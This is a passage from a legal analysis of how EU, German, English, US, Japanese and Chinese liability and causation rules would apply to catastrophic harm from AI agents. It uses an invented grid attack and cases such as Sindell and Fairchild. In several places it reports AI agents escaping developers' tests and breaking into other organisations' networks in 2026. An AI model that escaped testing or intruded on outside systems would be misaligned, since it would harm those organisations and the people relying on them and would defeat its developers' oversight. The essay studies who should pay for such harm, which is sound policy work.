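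The power company would have to claim for its own loss under national law, which the directive leaves in place for claims on other grounds. German law would still help it by shifting the burden of proof on fault. In 1968 the Federal Court of Justice heard the claim of a chicken farmer whose hens had died of fowl pest after a vet injected them with a contaminated vaccine. The court held that once a claimant proves that a defect in the product caused the damage, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault, because only the manufacturer can see how the product was made. The hens were business property, so the rule should also cover the company's transformers. The company would still have to prove the defect and the causal link, without the help of Article 9 or the presumptions in Article 10.

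The exclusion matters more as the harm gets larger. An attack on a national grid would injure some people, but companies and public bodies would probably bear most of the cost. Even injured people would get little from a right to compensation if the developer were bankrupt. Member states may not cap the developer's liability to injured people, but they may set up compensation schemes for those who cannot collect, preferably without using public money.

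### The defence for undiscoverable defects

A developer can escape liability, even for a proven defect, if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development risk defence. The test is objective, so a developer cannot rely on the defence merely because it does not fully understand its own product. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer knew or what was normal in its industry.

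The developer also has to show that nobody could have discovered the defect. If a competent team could have found in testing that the agent sometimes broke into other people's networks, the defect was discoverable, even if no one could explain what inside the model caused it. After the real intrusions by AI agents in 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that testers could not have thought to look for such behavior.

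The developer's position also gets worse over time, at least for a model on its own servers. A company that can still update a product keeps control of it, and the relevant knowledge then includes what people learn while it has that control. If researchers publish a test in June that exposes the fault, the developer can hardly rely on what was known when the model launched in March.

The defence would be strongest for a kind of harm that nobody had seen or knew how to test for, and some catastrophes might begin with such a harm. Member states may, however, keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable for undiscoverable defects, as Finland intends to do. They may also introduce such rules for specific categories of products, if they justify them in the public interest and notify the Commission first. A state could try to introduce such a rule for frontier models. Germany, the Netherlands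 and Sweden are among those that have chosen to keep the defence.

### Late and uneven national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line with the directive. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer of 2026. In August, Reed Smith counted drafts in twelve more countries and found no known progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's lower house passed its law in the second week of October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's parliament still had no government bill five days before the deadline, Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

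The delays affect claimants because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If the ventilator had stopped in Vienna and Austria still had no new law, the patient could not rely on Article 10 against the developer. The court would have to interpret existing Austrian law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allowed, and she might be able to sue the Austrian state for missing the deadline.

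National laws will also differ more than intended. Finland and Sweden have drafted a less demanding version of "excessive difficulties", which would make Article 10(4) easier to use there. The directive generally forbids states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own, so the Court of Justice may have to decide whether the two countries can do this.

### The proposed AI Liability Directive

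In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability leaves out. It would have applied to fault-based claims by companies as well as individuals, for any loss that national law compensates. Wiggin's *EU AI Liability Directive* quotes the Commission's reasoning that rules requiring victims to prove a wrongful act "are not suited" to damage caused by AI, because AI is complex, autonomous and opaque.

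The proposal had three main parts. A court could order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it, if the claim was plausible and the claimant had already made reasonable attempts to get the evidence. Someone still deciding whether to sue could also request disclosure. The court could also order the defendant to preserve evidence, which would have given claimants some protection against routine deletion.

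If the defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. For example, if a developer withheld its safeguard tests, a court might presume that it had tested the safeguard inadequately. This presumption was narrower than the one in Directive 2024/2853, under which a court presumes that the product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.

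Under the last part, the court would presume that the defendant's fault had influenced the AI system's output, or its failure to produce one, if that was reasonably likely. The claimant first had to establish the fault, by proof or through the presumption for disobedience, and the fault had to be a breach of a duty meant to protect against that kind of damage. She also had to prove that the output, or the failure to produce one, had caused the damage. So a claimant who proved that the developer had skipped a required test, and that the agent's commands burnt out the transformers, would not have to trace how the missing test led to those commands.

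That would have been valuable to the power company, but only at the end of its case. Courts could order disclosure and preservation of evidence only for high-risk systems, and the agent would probably not have been one. For other systems, the presumption about the output applied only if the court thought causation was excessively difficult to prove. The power company would have had help proving causation but very little help proving carelessness, the other main gap in its proof.

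| Claimant in the German blackout | Directive 2024/2853 | AI Liability Directive as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with brain damage | Covered, without proof of fault | Covered if somebody was at fault |
| Householder with a burnt-out freezer | Covered, without proof of fault | Covered if somebody was at fault |
| Power company with burnt-out transformers | Not covered | Covered if somebody was at fault |
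| Factory that lost a day's sales | Not covered | Covered only if national law compensates that loss |

### Too little help, or too much

In a 2023 article, Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, called the Commission's 2022 proposals half-hearted and said they relied too much on disclosure and a few narrowly defined presumptions. The patient's case supports his criticism whenever the malfunction is not obvious. She then needs an expert to interpret the developer's records before she can show that a safety rule was broken or that a defect is likely. Article 9 gives her access to the records but does not provide an expert.

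Hacker went further in a 2024 study for the European Parliament's research service and recommended extending the AI Liability Directive to general-purpose AI and turning it into a wider law on software. Stieffatre reports in *AI Liability Directive should be extended and include strict liability* that Hacker also urged the Commission to consider the Parliament's 2020 call for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. A study the Parliament published in July 2025 found neither directive sufficient for high-risk AI and recommended a separate strict liability law, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High Risk AI Systems*.

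Businesses and their allies in the Parliament have the opposite complaint. The Parliament's internal market committee called the AI Liability Directive "premature and unnecessary". According to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*, the committee objected that the Commission's case rested on hypothetical scenarios and warned of excessive litigation, particularly when investors fund lawsuits for a share of the winnings. The product directive has raised similar worries. Slides by the German medical-device association BVMed (2026) list easier collective claims and the spread of litigation funding among the new risks for manufacturers.

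A plausible claim can still be weak, and disclosure costs money whether or not the claim succeeds. Suppose a claimant has a 5 per cent chance of winning €1 million, and finding and presenting the records would cost the developer €150,000. Fighting the case would cost the developer €200,000 on average (€50,000 in expected damages plus €150,000 for disclosure), so it might rationally pay up to €200,000 to settle a claim worth €50,000.

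This danger is smaller in Europe than it would be under the same rule in the United States, because in most European countries the loser pays at least part of the winner's costs. If a losing claimant repaid the full €150,000, the developer's average cost would fall to €57,500. An injured individual may be unable to repay that much, but an investor could, which is a reason to make litigation funders liable for costs. Careful firms have less to fear from the presumptions than from disclosure. A developer can avoid the presumption for non-disclosure by disclosing, and the presumption for excessive difficulty applies only if the claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely.

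### Why the Commission withdrew the proposal

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, and formally withdrew it on 6 October. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that American pressure may have played a part, but points out that the proposal was already in trouble. The Commission was also trying to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

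Axel Voss, the conservative German member leading the Parliament's work on the proposal, warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability. But according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, his own political group, the centre-right European People's Party, backed the committee opinion against the proposal. In December 2025 the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the proposal's withdrawal in court.

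### The dispute of October 2026

AI liability came up again after AI agents escaped from their developers' tests and broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. On 22 October, during a debate in Strasbourg on global AI rules, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over the issue. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

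Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She argued that Europe cannot shape global rules for AI if its developers fall behind their American and Chinese competitors. Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed national governments for the lack of progress on the old proposal and said the AI Act and the new product directive already deal with parts of the problem (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

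Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already answered the argument about the rulebook in an interview that month. The Commission can now fine the developers of general-purpose models, but a fine does not compensate victims or help them prove fault or causation. This is a good answer in the power company's case, since the company would get no money from a fine and cannot use the product directive.

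Van Sparrentak's comparison with ordinary products is less convincing. She asked why AI companies should escape liability when the maker of an exploding phone charger does not. For injured individuals, the new directive puts AI and phone chargers under the same rules, and it excludes damage to a company's equipment in both cases. Her argument about testing is stronger, because an AI system is more likely than a phone charger to escape the laboratory and attack another business before it goes on sale.

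Bringing back the 2022 text would not fully meet that concern, because its disclosure orders covered only high-risk AI systems, and a general-purpose agent in a test may have no high-risk use. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a framework based on what a model can do. Stanciuc reports that Altman raised it after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, and that it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks autonomously.

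## Pollution and toxic exposure, where the cause cannot be traced

The European presumptions help a claimant who knows which product hurt her, but people who fall ill from pollution often don't know the source of their illness. The disease may appear decades after the exposure, people who were never exposed may also get it, and several companies may have released the same substance. An attack by an AI agent could pose the same problem if several developers' models were capable of it and no one could tell from the logs which model had carried it out.

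### Whether a substance can cause a disease, and whether it did

Lawyers divide causation in these cases into two parts. General causation means the substance can cause the disease, and specific causation means it caused the disease in a particular person. According to *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases*, American courts broadly agree that a claimant must prove both.

Green, Freedman and Gordis's *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (2011) explains that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, deals with general causation, which is whether a substance can cause a disease. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, describes two sciences that supplement epidemiology. Toxicologists test doses on animals and human cells, because giving people toxic doses would be unethical, and exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance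 entered the claimant's body.

In the power company's case, general causation would mean that an agent running on the developer's model can break into a grid operator's network and burn out transformers. Specific causation would mean that such an agent did so that night.

Population figures cannot identify the patients whose illness a substance caused, but courts sometimes use them to estimate the chance for one patient. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people get a disease without exposure to a chemical, and 25 in every 10,000 get it with exposure. The relative risk is 25/10, or 2.5. Of the 25 exposed patients, 10 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that the chemical made the difference for any one of them is 15/25, or 60 per cent. In general:

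*probability that the exposure caused the disease = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk*

A relative risk of 2 means a probability of exactly 50 per cent that the exposure caused the claimant's illness. The claimant must prove that causation is more likely than not, so if she relies on population figures alone, she has to show that the exposure more than doubled her risk.

Enid Costello would have lost under this rule. She worked at a factory in Ellesmere Port from 1966 to 1984 and died in 2006 of mesothelioma, a cancer whose cause is almost always asbestos. Her employer had wrongly exposed staff to asbestos dust, though she worked away from the factory floor, where it was thickest. The trial judge estimated that the dust had raised her risk from 24 cases per million, the level due to asbestos in ordinary air, to 28.39, as Lord Phillips recounts in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif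 (UK) Limited* (2011). That is a relative risk of about 1.18, so the chance that the factory's dust caused her cancer was about 15 per cent. The judge dismissed the claim, and Costello's family won on appeal only because England has a special rule for mesothelioma.

The doubled-risk rule treats similar companies very differently. A company that raises a risk by 90 per cent causes 9 of every 19 cases among the people it exposes and pays for none of them. One that raises it by 110 per cent causes 11 of every 21 cases and pays for all 21. The formula can also understate a company's responsibility, because a count of extra cases may miss most of the harm if a chemical makes people ill ten years earlier than they otherwise would have been.

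Lord Phillips thought a relative risk only just above 2 was a "tenuous basis" for deciding what had caused one person's disease, because the probability is then barely over 50% and the studies may not be representative. The Texas Supreme Court accepted the threshold of 2 in a 1997 case but said that exceeding it was not enough by itself.

The power company may be able to get better figures than most pollution victims. Nobody could repeat Costello's working life a thousand times with and without the dust, but the break-in might be rerun with the released safeguard and with a working one. In the invented rerun, there were 40 break-ins with the released safeguard and 4 with the working one. That is a relative risk of 10, far above the 2 that the doubled-risk rule requires.

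### Two hunters and 200 drug companies

In November 1945 Charles Summers went quail hunting in California with Harold Tice and a Mr Simonson. When a bird flew up, Tice and Simonson, who were 75 yards from Summers, both fired at it in his direction, and a pellet hit his eye. Both men were using the same size of shot, so nobody could tell who had fired the pellet. Each was equally likely to have done so, which put the probability against each at 50 per cent, just short of the standard of proof.

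In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had carelessly fired towards Summers, and he could not show whose pellet hit him. The Supreme Court of California put the burden on each hunter to show that he had not fired it, and held both liable for all the damage because neither could. If Summers had been required to identify which of them hit him, both might have escaped liability.

Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES while pregnant with her. DES was a synthetic oestrogen sold to prevent miscarriages, and about 200 companies had made it from the same formula. Sindell could not identify which of them had made her mother's pills. Five companies remained in the case on appeal.

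In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California refused to apply the *Summers* rule unchanged, because the company that had made the pills might not be among the defendants. It also rejected two arguments for holding the whole industry responsible. The court found that copying one another's tests did not amount to a common plan, and that it would be unfair to make companies pay for others' pills on the grounds that they had followed industry standards, since the government had largely set those standards.

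By four votes to three, the Supreme Court of California then adopted a new rule. If Sindell sued the makers of a "substantial share" of the DES her mother might have taken, each would owe a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. In 1985 the court held that one maker's 10 per cent of the market was not a substantial share. In 1988 it confirmed that each maker owes only its own share, even if the claimant then recovers less than the full damages.

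The table applies the rule to a judgment of $1 million, using invented market shares. In the last column, company D has proved that it started selling DES only after the claimant was born, and the court has recalculated the shares among the remaining makers.

| Company | Market share | Owes at first | Owes once D is cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $400,000 | $444,000 |
| B | 25% | $250,000 | $278,000 |
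| C | 15% | $150,000 | $167,000 |
| D | 10% | $100,000 | Nothing |
| Companies not sued | 10% | $100,000, which the claimant loses | $111,000, which the claimant loses |

Justice Richardson objected in dissent that a company could have to pay even though it was much more likely than not that it had nothing to do with the claimant's illness. That is true of every company in the table. The majority replied that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. If 1,000 women sue and company A's pills injured 400 of them, paying 40 per cent of every judgment costs A about the same as paying 400 judgments in full. This is a good answer when there are many claimants but does not work when there is only one.

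Richardson also objected that the companies could no more disprove causation than Sindell could prove it. The majority accepted that the companies had no better access to the evidence but shifted the burden anyway, reasoning that careless companies should bear the cost before an innocent patient does. *Sindell* is therefore a precedent for shifting the burden when nobody knows the facts, even if the defendant has not hidden or lost anything.

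### Paying for an increase in risk

English courts faced a similar problem in asbestos cases. Mesothelioma typically appears at least 30 years after the exposure, and by then the victim may have worked with asbestos for several employers. Nobody can tell whose fibres started the cancer. If three employers were responsible for 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the exposure, no single employer is more likely than not to have caused the disease, so under the ordinary standard of proof the victim loses against all three.

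In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an employer could be liable for materially increasing the risk of a worker's disease. The judges relied on the 1973 case of McGhee, a brick worker who developed dermatitis after cycling home covered in dust because his employer provided no showers. Doctors could say that a shower would have reduced his risk, but not that it would have prevented the disease.

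In *Barker v Corus* (2006), unrelated to the Californian *Barker* case about the loader, the Lords softened the new rule by limiting each employer's liability to its share of the risk, much as *Sindell* had done. Many of the old employers were insolvent, so victims would have gone uncompensated for those companies' shares. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma the same year, making any responsible employer liable for the full amount. Costello's employer therefore owed full compensation for a cancer that it had about a 15 per cent chance of causing. Lord Phillips called the consequences for such employers "draconian".

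For catastrophic AI harm, the choice between liability by shares and full liability would mostly determine who bears the loss if one of the developers is bankrupt. Suppose two careless developers each contributed half the risk of a power company's $200 million loss, and one is now bankrupt. The company would recover $100 million from the other developer under liability by shares, or the whole $200 million under full liability.

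Judges have applied the *Fairchild* rule narrowly. A premature baby named Wilsher went blind after hospital staff carelessly gave him too much oxygen, but four other conditions he had could also have blinded him. The Lords held that the increased risk was not enough to prove that the oxygen caused his blindness. Lord Hoffmann said in the *Corus* case that the competing causes must work in the same way, so the rule does not cover lung cancer that either asbestos or smoking could have caused.

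The power company's claim would resemble *Fairchild* if agents from two careless developers entered its network on the same night and nobody could tell whose commands burnt out the transformers. But it would resemble the baby's claim if the transformers might equally have failed because of lightning or old insulation.

Lord Rodger added in *Fairchild* that the claimant must have proved everything he could, leaving only what science alone could resolve. This limits the rule to facts the claimant could not have established. A court would have little reason to extend it to a power company that could have settled the point with the developer's logs, or with reruns that nobody carried out.

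### Mercury at the factory gate

Japan's courts dealt with causation in a group of pollution cases in the early 1970s. The most useful one for AI governance is the Niigata District Court's judgment of September 1971. People living along the Agano River had suffered mercury poisoning after eating its fish, and they sued Showa Denko, which owned a chemical plant upstream. The company blamed farm chemicals that it said had washed into the river after an earthquake in 1964.

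The court divided causation into three links: which substance had caused the disease, how it had reached the victims, and whether the factory had produced and released it. The victims had to prove the first two, but circumstantial evidence was enough if it was consistent with the science. Once they had traced the poison to the factory gate, the court would presume the third link unless the company proved that its plant could not have been the source. Showa Denko lost because it failed to prove this.

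The reasoning was that outsiders could study patients, fish and river mud, but only the company knew what happened inside its plant. It would be unreasonable to expect villagers to reconstruct a chemical process, especially since the company had already closed the production line.

In 1972, a court relied on epidemiology to hold six companies jointly liable for asthma among residents near a petrochemical complex in Yokkaichi. The residents did not have to show which company's smoke each of them had breathed.

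Of the pollution cases, Niigata is probably the best guide to the grid break-in. The power company could use its network logs to identify the commands that did the damage and trace them to the developer's servers. Only the developer can examine what the model did before the commands left those servers. A court that followed the Niigata judgment would require the power company to trace the attack to the servers and the developer to show that its model was not the source.

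The approach has two limits. The Niigata presumption concerned the source of the mercury, so a similar presumption for AI would not establish that the developer had been careless. And an attacker may route commands through rented or stolen computers in several countries, so investigators might be unable to trace the attack anywhere near a developer.

### Germany's presumption, and how a plant escapes it

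Germany's Environmental Liability Act, the *Umwelthaftungsgesetz (UmweltHG)* (1990), contains a presumption of causation. The owner of a listed plant, such as a large power station or a cement works, is strictly liable if its pollution kills or injures someone or damages property. The victim still has to link the damage to the plant, and sections 6 to 10 are meant to make this easier.

Under section 6, the court presumes that a plant caused the damage if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances. The judge considers how the plant was running, what it used and released and in what concentrations, the weather, when and where the damage occurred, and the pattern of the injuries. A victim with damaged lungs must therefore show more than general causation (that chlorine can damage lungs), because it also matters whether the plant was releasing enough chlorine and whether the wind was blowing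 towards her house.

The presumption does not apply if the owner ran the plant properly, meaning that there was no disruption and the owner complied with its special operating duties. These are the duties in permits, official orders and regulations that aim to prevent the kind of pollution in question. If the rules required regular checks, the court presumes compliance as long as the owner carried out the checks at the relevant time and they showed no sign of a breach. It also presumes compliance if the pollution happened more than ten years before the claim.

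Section 7 removes the presumption if something else, such as the victim's smoking, could also have caused the damage. But if several plants could have caused it, their operators cannot avoid the presumption just by blaming one another.

Sections 8 to 10 give victims and plant owners rights to information. A victim who has facts suggesting that a plant caused the damage can require its owner to disclose the equipment, the substances used and released, their concentrations, and the special operating duties. She can inspect the owner's documents if the answer seems incomplete or wrong, or does not arrive within a reasonable time. The owner can refuse if the law requires secrecy or if its own interest in secrecy outweighs her interest in the information. She can also request information from the authorities that license or monitor the plant. An owner facing a claim has similar rights against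 the victim, the authorities and the owners of other plants.

The exception for proper operation matters because pollution can harm people even when a plant stays within its permit. Someone who has lived for twenty years beside a plant with a lenient permit gets no presumption, although slow, lawful pollution is often the hardest to trace. The presumption does apply to accidents such as a burst pipe, where an injured neighbour may hardly need it. Much of the evidence of proper operation also comes from the owner's own checks.

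The exception does give owners a reason to comply, and it spares them from having to prove, whenever a neighbour falls ill, that they did not cause the illness. But Bartsch's *Enforcement of environmental liability in the case of uncertain causality and asymmetric information* found, using an economic model in which outsiders cannot observe a company's precautions, that the German presumption could not ensure optimal precaution.

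The German act covers only harm that spreads through soil, air or water, so it does not cover the grid break-in. A legislature that copied it for AI would have to decide what makes a model "suited" to an attack. The natural evidence would be a test showing the model could carry out such an attack, together with proof that it had access to the network at the time.

The two exceptions would need more care. Frontier developers' existing duties are so broad that nearly every developer could produce some document showing compliance. The requirement of no disruption would limit this, since it is hard to describe an agent's attack on a power grid as undisturbed operation. Section 7 would be the bigger obstacle, because human hackers can also break into power networks and a developer could almost always point to another suitable cause. The presumption would then disappear in the cases the legislature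 wrote it for.

### China's reversed burden

China's rule is much broader. Under Article 1230 of the Civil Code, which took effect in 2021, a defendant accused of pollution or ecological damage must prove that its conduct did not cause the harm. The article has no exception for a plant that complied with its permit. The 2009 Tort Liability Law already contained this rule for pollution, and the Supreme People's Court had told judges to reverse the burden as early as 2001.

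Since 2015 the Supreme People's Court has nevertheless required claimants to produce evidence of a connection between the pollution and the damage. The polluter can then disprove causation by showing, for example, that its discharge could not cause that kind of damage, that the discharge never reached the place where the damage occurred, or that the damage occurred before the discharge.

Lü Zhongmei and colleagues' 2011 study of about a thousand Chinese environmental judgments found that courts often left the burden of proving causation with the victim instead of reversing it. Most of those judgments predate the 2009 law, so they are weak evidence about current practice.

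One reason is probably that a literal reversal goes too far. If a fish farmer only had to show that his fish had died and that a factory somewhere upstream had discharged waste, the factory would have to disprove causation whenever fish died downstream. Judges who think this unfair can ask for more proof of a "connection" until the victim has to prove causation again. A legislature that wants courts to keep the burden reversed should therefore specify how much the claimant has to show first. The Niigata judgment specified this with its links, and Germany's section 6 does so with its list of circumstances.

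### Liability for failing to test

All these rules accept that the science is uncertain and decide who should bear the consequences. Two American law professors argued in 1997 that companies had helped create that uncertainty.

Wendy Wagner argues in *Choosing Ignorance* that a manufacturer that does no research can usually avoid liability, because victims and government programmes are unlikely to do the research instead. *Beyond Tort* cites a 2001 estimate that scientists had studied only 3,500 of the 60,000 to 70,000 chemicals in commercial use in North America well enough to assess their health risks.

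A company can save money by not finding out whether its product is dangerous. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its new solvent is dangerous and would do $500 million of harm. A reliable test would cost $5 million, and a safer formula would cost another $20 million if the test found a problem, so testing costs $7 million on average. If the company does not test, victims of a dangerous solvent have only a 5 per cent chance of proving causation, so its expected liability is $2.5 million (10 per cent of 5 per cent of $500 million). Not testing therefore saves the company $4.5 million on average, but leaves the public facing an expected loss of $50 million.

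Wagner proposed shifting the burden of proof on causation to manufacturers that had not done basic safety tests. In the example, a company that could not disprove causation would then expect to pay $50 million in liability for a dangerous solvent, so the $7 million test would be worth paying for.

Margaret Berger went further in the *Columbia Law Review*, where she argued for removing general causation from the claim and basing liability on the company's failure to investigate its product's risks and disclose what it knew. On her view, a company that exposes people to a substance without finding out whether it is dangerous has already wronged them. A court can establish whether the company did the research even if no one can ever establish scientifically whether the substance made a particular person ill.

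The main objection is that companies would pay for diseases they had not caused. Cancer is common, and if the solvent is harmless but untested, everyone who used it and later developed cancer could sue. The company might withdraw a useful product because of claims over cancers it did not cause. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the courts' traditional rules against critics of this kind. Regulators can restrict a substance on suspicion, but a damages award makes one party pay another on the ground that it injured them.

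This objection is stronger against Berger's version than against Wagner's, which lets the company win by showing that its product was harmless. But the company may be unable to show this if it skipped a study that would have taken twenty years, and it is hard to prove that a chemical never causes a disease.

Both proposals also require a court to decide how much testing is enough. If the standard is a fixed list of tests, companies will run only those, but if it is whatever a reasonable company would have done, every claimant's expert will name another study the company should have run. A company can also satisfy a testing duty with a study designed to find no harm. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include better scientific oversight as well as changes to liability rules.

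Wagner's proposal looks more practical for frontier AI than it did for chemicals. A developer can test an agent on a simulated power network thousands of times before release, whereas illnesses caused by chemicals can take decades to appear. If the developer has kept the old model version, it can often run a missing test even after an accident, so a careful developer could still defend itself if the burden of proof shifted.

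Berger's proposal is less useful to the power company, which can easily prove general causation. Once an agent has burnt out a row of transformers, the company doesn't need a study to show that agents can do so. It is harder for the company to show that a test would have revealed the fault and led to a better safeguard. A rule modelled on Wagner's could have courts presume both if the developer had never tested whether its agents would break into other people's networks.

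### Several suspect models, or one unprecedented event

Suppose the power company's logs show activity by an AI agent that can be traced only as far as a rented server. Three developers had models that could have carried out the attack, and each denies that its model did.

Under the *Summers* rule, each developer would have to pay for all the damage unless it proved that its model was not responsible. But the rule would apply only if the power company sued every developer whose model might have been responsible and proved that each had been careless. It would therefore help the power company if it could not identify the model responsible, but not if it could not prove carelessness.

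If the power company can meet those conditions, the rule should work better for AI than it did for the hunters. Tice and Simonson could not find out whose pellet it was, but a developer that runs its model on its own servers can search its logs for the commands that reached the power company. Two of the three developers might clear themselves within days, leaving the third to face the claim alone. Any developer that deleted its logs early would lose the chance to clear itself, so the rule gives developers a strong reason to keep them.

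Models with published weights do not fit this scheme. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own machines, so the developer has no logs of the attack and cannot prove that its model was not involved. Under *Summers* it could owe the whole $200 million because two competitors had cleared themselves, even if the attack used a fourth model that nobody had suspected. Dividing liability by shares would reduce what the developer owes, but the shares would have to be based on something other than sales.

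DES was the same drug whoever made it, so market share was a fair measure of each company's responsibility. AI models differ in how often they misbehave. Suppose developer A's agents carry out 70 per cent of all tasks and break into a network once in every ten million tasks, while developer B's carry out 30 per cent and break in ten times as often. A's share of the risk is 70 out of 370, or about 19 per cent, and B's is about 81 per cent. Dividing the damages by market share would charge A almost four times its share of the risk.

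A single catastrophe also weakens *Sindell*'s main argument, because there would be no long series of claims over which the payments could average out. If A pays 19 per cent of one enormous loss, it has paid either far too much or far too little. The argument from incentives still holds, because before the attack A could expect to pay in proportion to the risk it was creating, so it would gain by making its agents safer. But the incentive depends on someone knowing the two error rates, and perhaps nobody would know them for an unprecedented kind of attack.

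Relative risk has the same weakness, because it requires a comparison between groups. This hardly matters when only one thing could have caused the harm, but it is a serious problem when a terrorist releases a pathogen after months of advice from a chatbot and the developer argues that the terrorist would have managed without it. There is no group of past attackers, some with the model's help and some without, from which to estimate the difference.

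The nearest substitute is an uplift trial, which some developers already run. Some volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with the model, and others attempt it without. Suppose 6 out of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 4 out of 100 without it. The relative risk is 1.5, so the chance that a successful attempt with the model would have failed without it is one in three, though with numbers this small the difference could be luck. The developer would owe nothing under the doubled-risk rule, but if it had been careless, it would owe full damages under a rule like the one Parliament adopted for mesothelioma.

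## Drug and vaccine injuries

Uplift trials borrow a method from medicine, where companies compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't before regulators approve it for sale. Regulators then collect reports of suspected side effects for as long as the drug is on the market. This evidence may show that a drug raises the risk of a stroke, but a patient who had a stroke after taking it may still be unable to prove that the drug was the cause.

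### Germany's presumption for medicines

Germany rewrote its drug law in 1976 after the sedative thalidomide left thousands of babies with malformed limbs. Section 84 of the Medicinal Products Act makes a company liable without fault if its medicine kills someone or substantially damages their health. The claimant must show either that the medicine's harmful effects exceed what is tolerable by the standards of medical knowledge, or that inadequate labelling or instructions led to the harm.

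She also has to prove causation. According to the law firm Noerr, a 2002 reform made this easier by having the court presume that the medicine caused the damage if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances of her case. The judge considers the medicine's composition and dose, how long she took it, what her symptoms were and when they began, and her health at the time. A study linking a painkiller to strokes is therefore not enough. Someone who took a single tablet a month before her stroke would probably fail, while someone who took it daily for a year might succeed.

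The presumption resembles the one in Germany's Environmental Liability Act and has the same weakness. It disappears if something else could also have caused the damage in the patient's case. If she smokes and has high blood pressure, the company may escape the presumption without proving that either caused her stroke.

A company generally can't escape the presumption by blaming another medicine, and the environmental act treats neighbouring plants the same way. The rule for medicines doesn't apply if the patient would have no claim over the other medicine for a reason unrelated to causation. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from escaping a presumption by showing that a competitor's model could also have attacked the grid.

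Section 84a gives the patient a right to information if facts justify assuming that the medicine caused her injury. She can ask the company for the side effects and interactions it knows of, the suspected cases reported to it, and anything else that bears on whether the harmful effects are acceptable. As under the environmental act, she can also ask the authorities, and secrecy can justify a refusal.

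### How patients have fared

In recent claims over Covid-19 vaccines, German patients have had more success obtaining information than damages. The regional court in Hof ruled for AstraZeneca in an early case, which Meister's *Haftung nach Impfung mit Vaxzevria* describes as the first judgment in the company's favour. In April 2024 the appeal court in Bamberg ruled partly for the patient, ordering AstraZeneca to disclose what it knew about the vaccine's side effects relating to a rare syndrome of blood clots and low platelets (dpa-AFX, 2024).

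German courts disagreed about how strong a patient's grounds for suspicion must be before she can ask for information. In August 2025 the Munich appeal court required a patient to show that the vaccine was probably the cause (OLG München, *Mögliche Ansprüche wegen Impfschaden nach dem AMG (hier verneint)*, 2025), which is the circular problem that Cen and colleagues describe. The Federal Court of Justice resolved this on 9 March 2026, in another claim against AstraZeneca. According to osna.fm, a plausible link is enough, even if the evidence points more strongly to other causes.

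The Munich court was already applying the plausibility test in April (OLG München, 2026), and the appeal court in Hamm reopened a claim against BioNTech that a lower court had rejected without consulting a medical expert, according to Brussels Signal (2026).

A patient who gets the information and proves causation may still lose because regulators approved the vaccine. In LG Nürnberg-Fürth's *Kein Schadensersatz und Schmerzensgeld nach Corona-Schutzimpfung* (2025), a regional court held that it had to accept that a vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks because the European Commission had fully approved it. That leaves patients with little except complaints about the labelling. Michigan once went further and barred most claims over approved drugs. The German position does not seem to be settled, because in November 2026 the Federal Court of Justice held that an insurer could not refuse to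 cover a man's legal costs on the ground that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, as Apotheke Adhoc's *Rechtsschutz bei möglichen Corona-Impfschäden* reports. A legislature that made causation easier to prove for AI but treated a licence as conclusive proof that the model was safe enough might help almost nobody.

Whether a claimant gets the presumption can also depend on whether the drug is licensed. Taylor Wessing's *The Life Sciences Legal Lens* (2026) describes a man who suffered a brain abscess and permanent neurological damage during a trial of an unapproved drug. A Frankfurt court held that the presumption did not cover trial drugs, so he had to prove causation without it. An AI presumption limited to released models would similarly exclude people harmed by models that escape during testing.

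The act also caps what a company owes at €600,000 per person and €120 million for everyone injured by the same medicine. Two hundred people with the maximum award would use up the whole amount, and 2,000 such people would get €60,000 each unless they could claim more under another law. The cap therefore reduces individual payments most when a medicine has injured the most people. Companies must hold insurance or a bank guarantee for these sums, so the money should be available.

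### Sanofi Pasteur and evidence without scientific consensus

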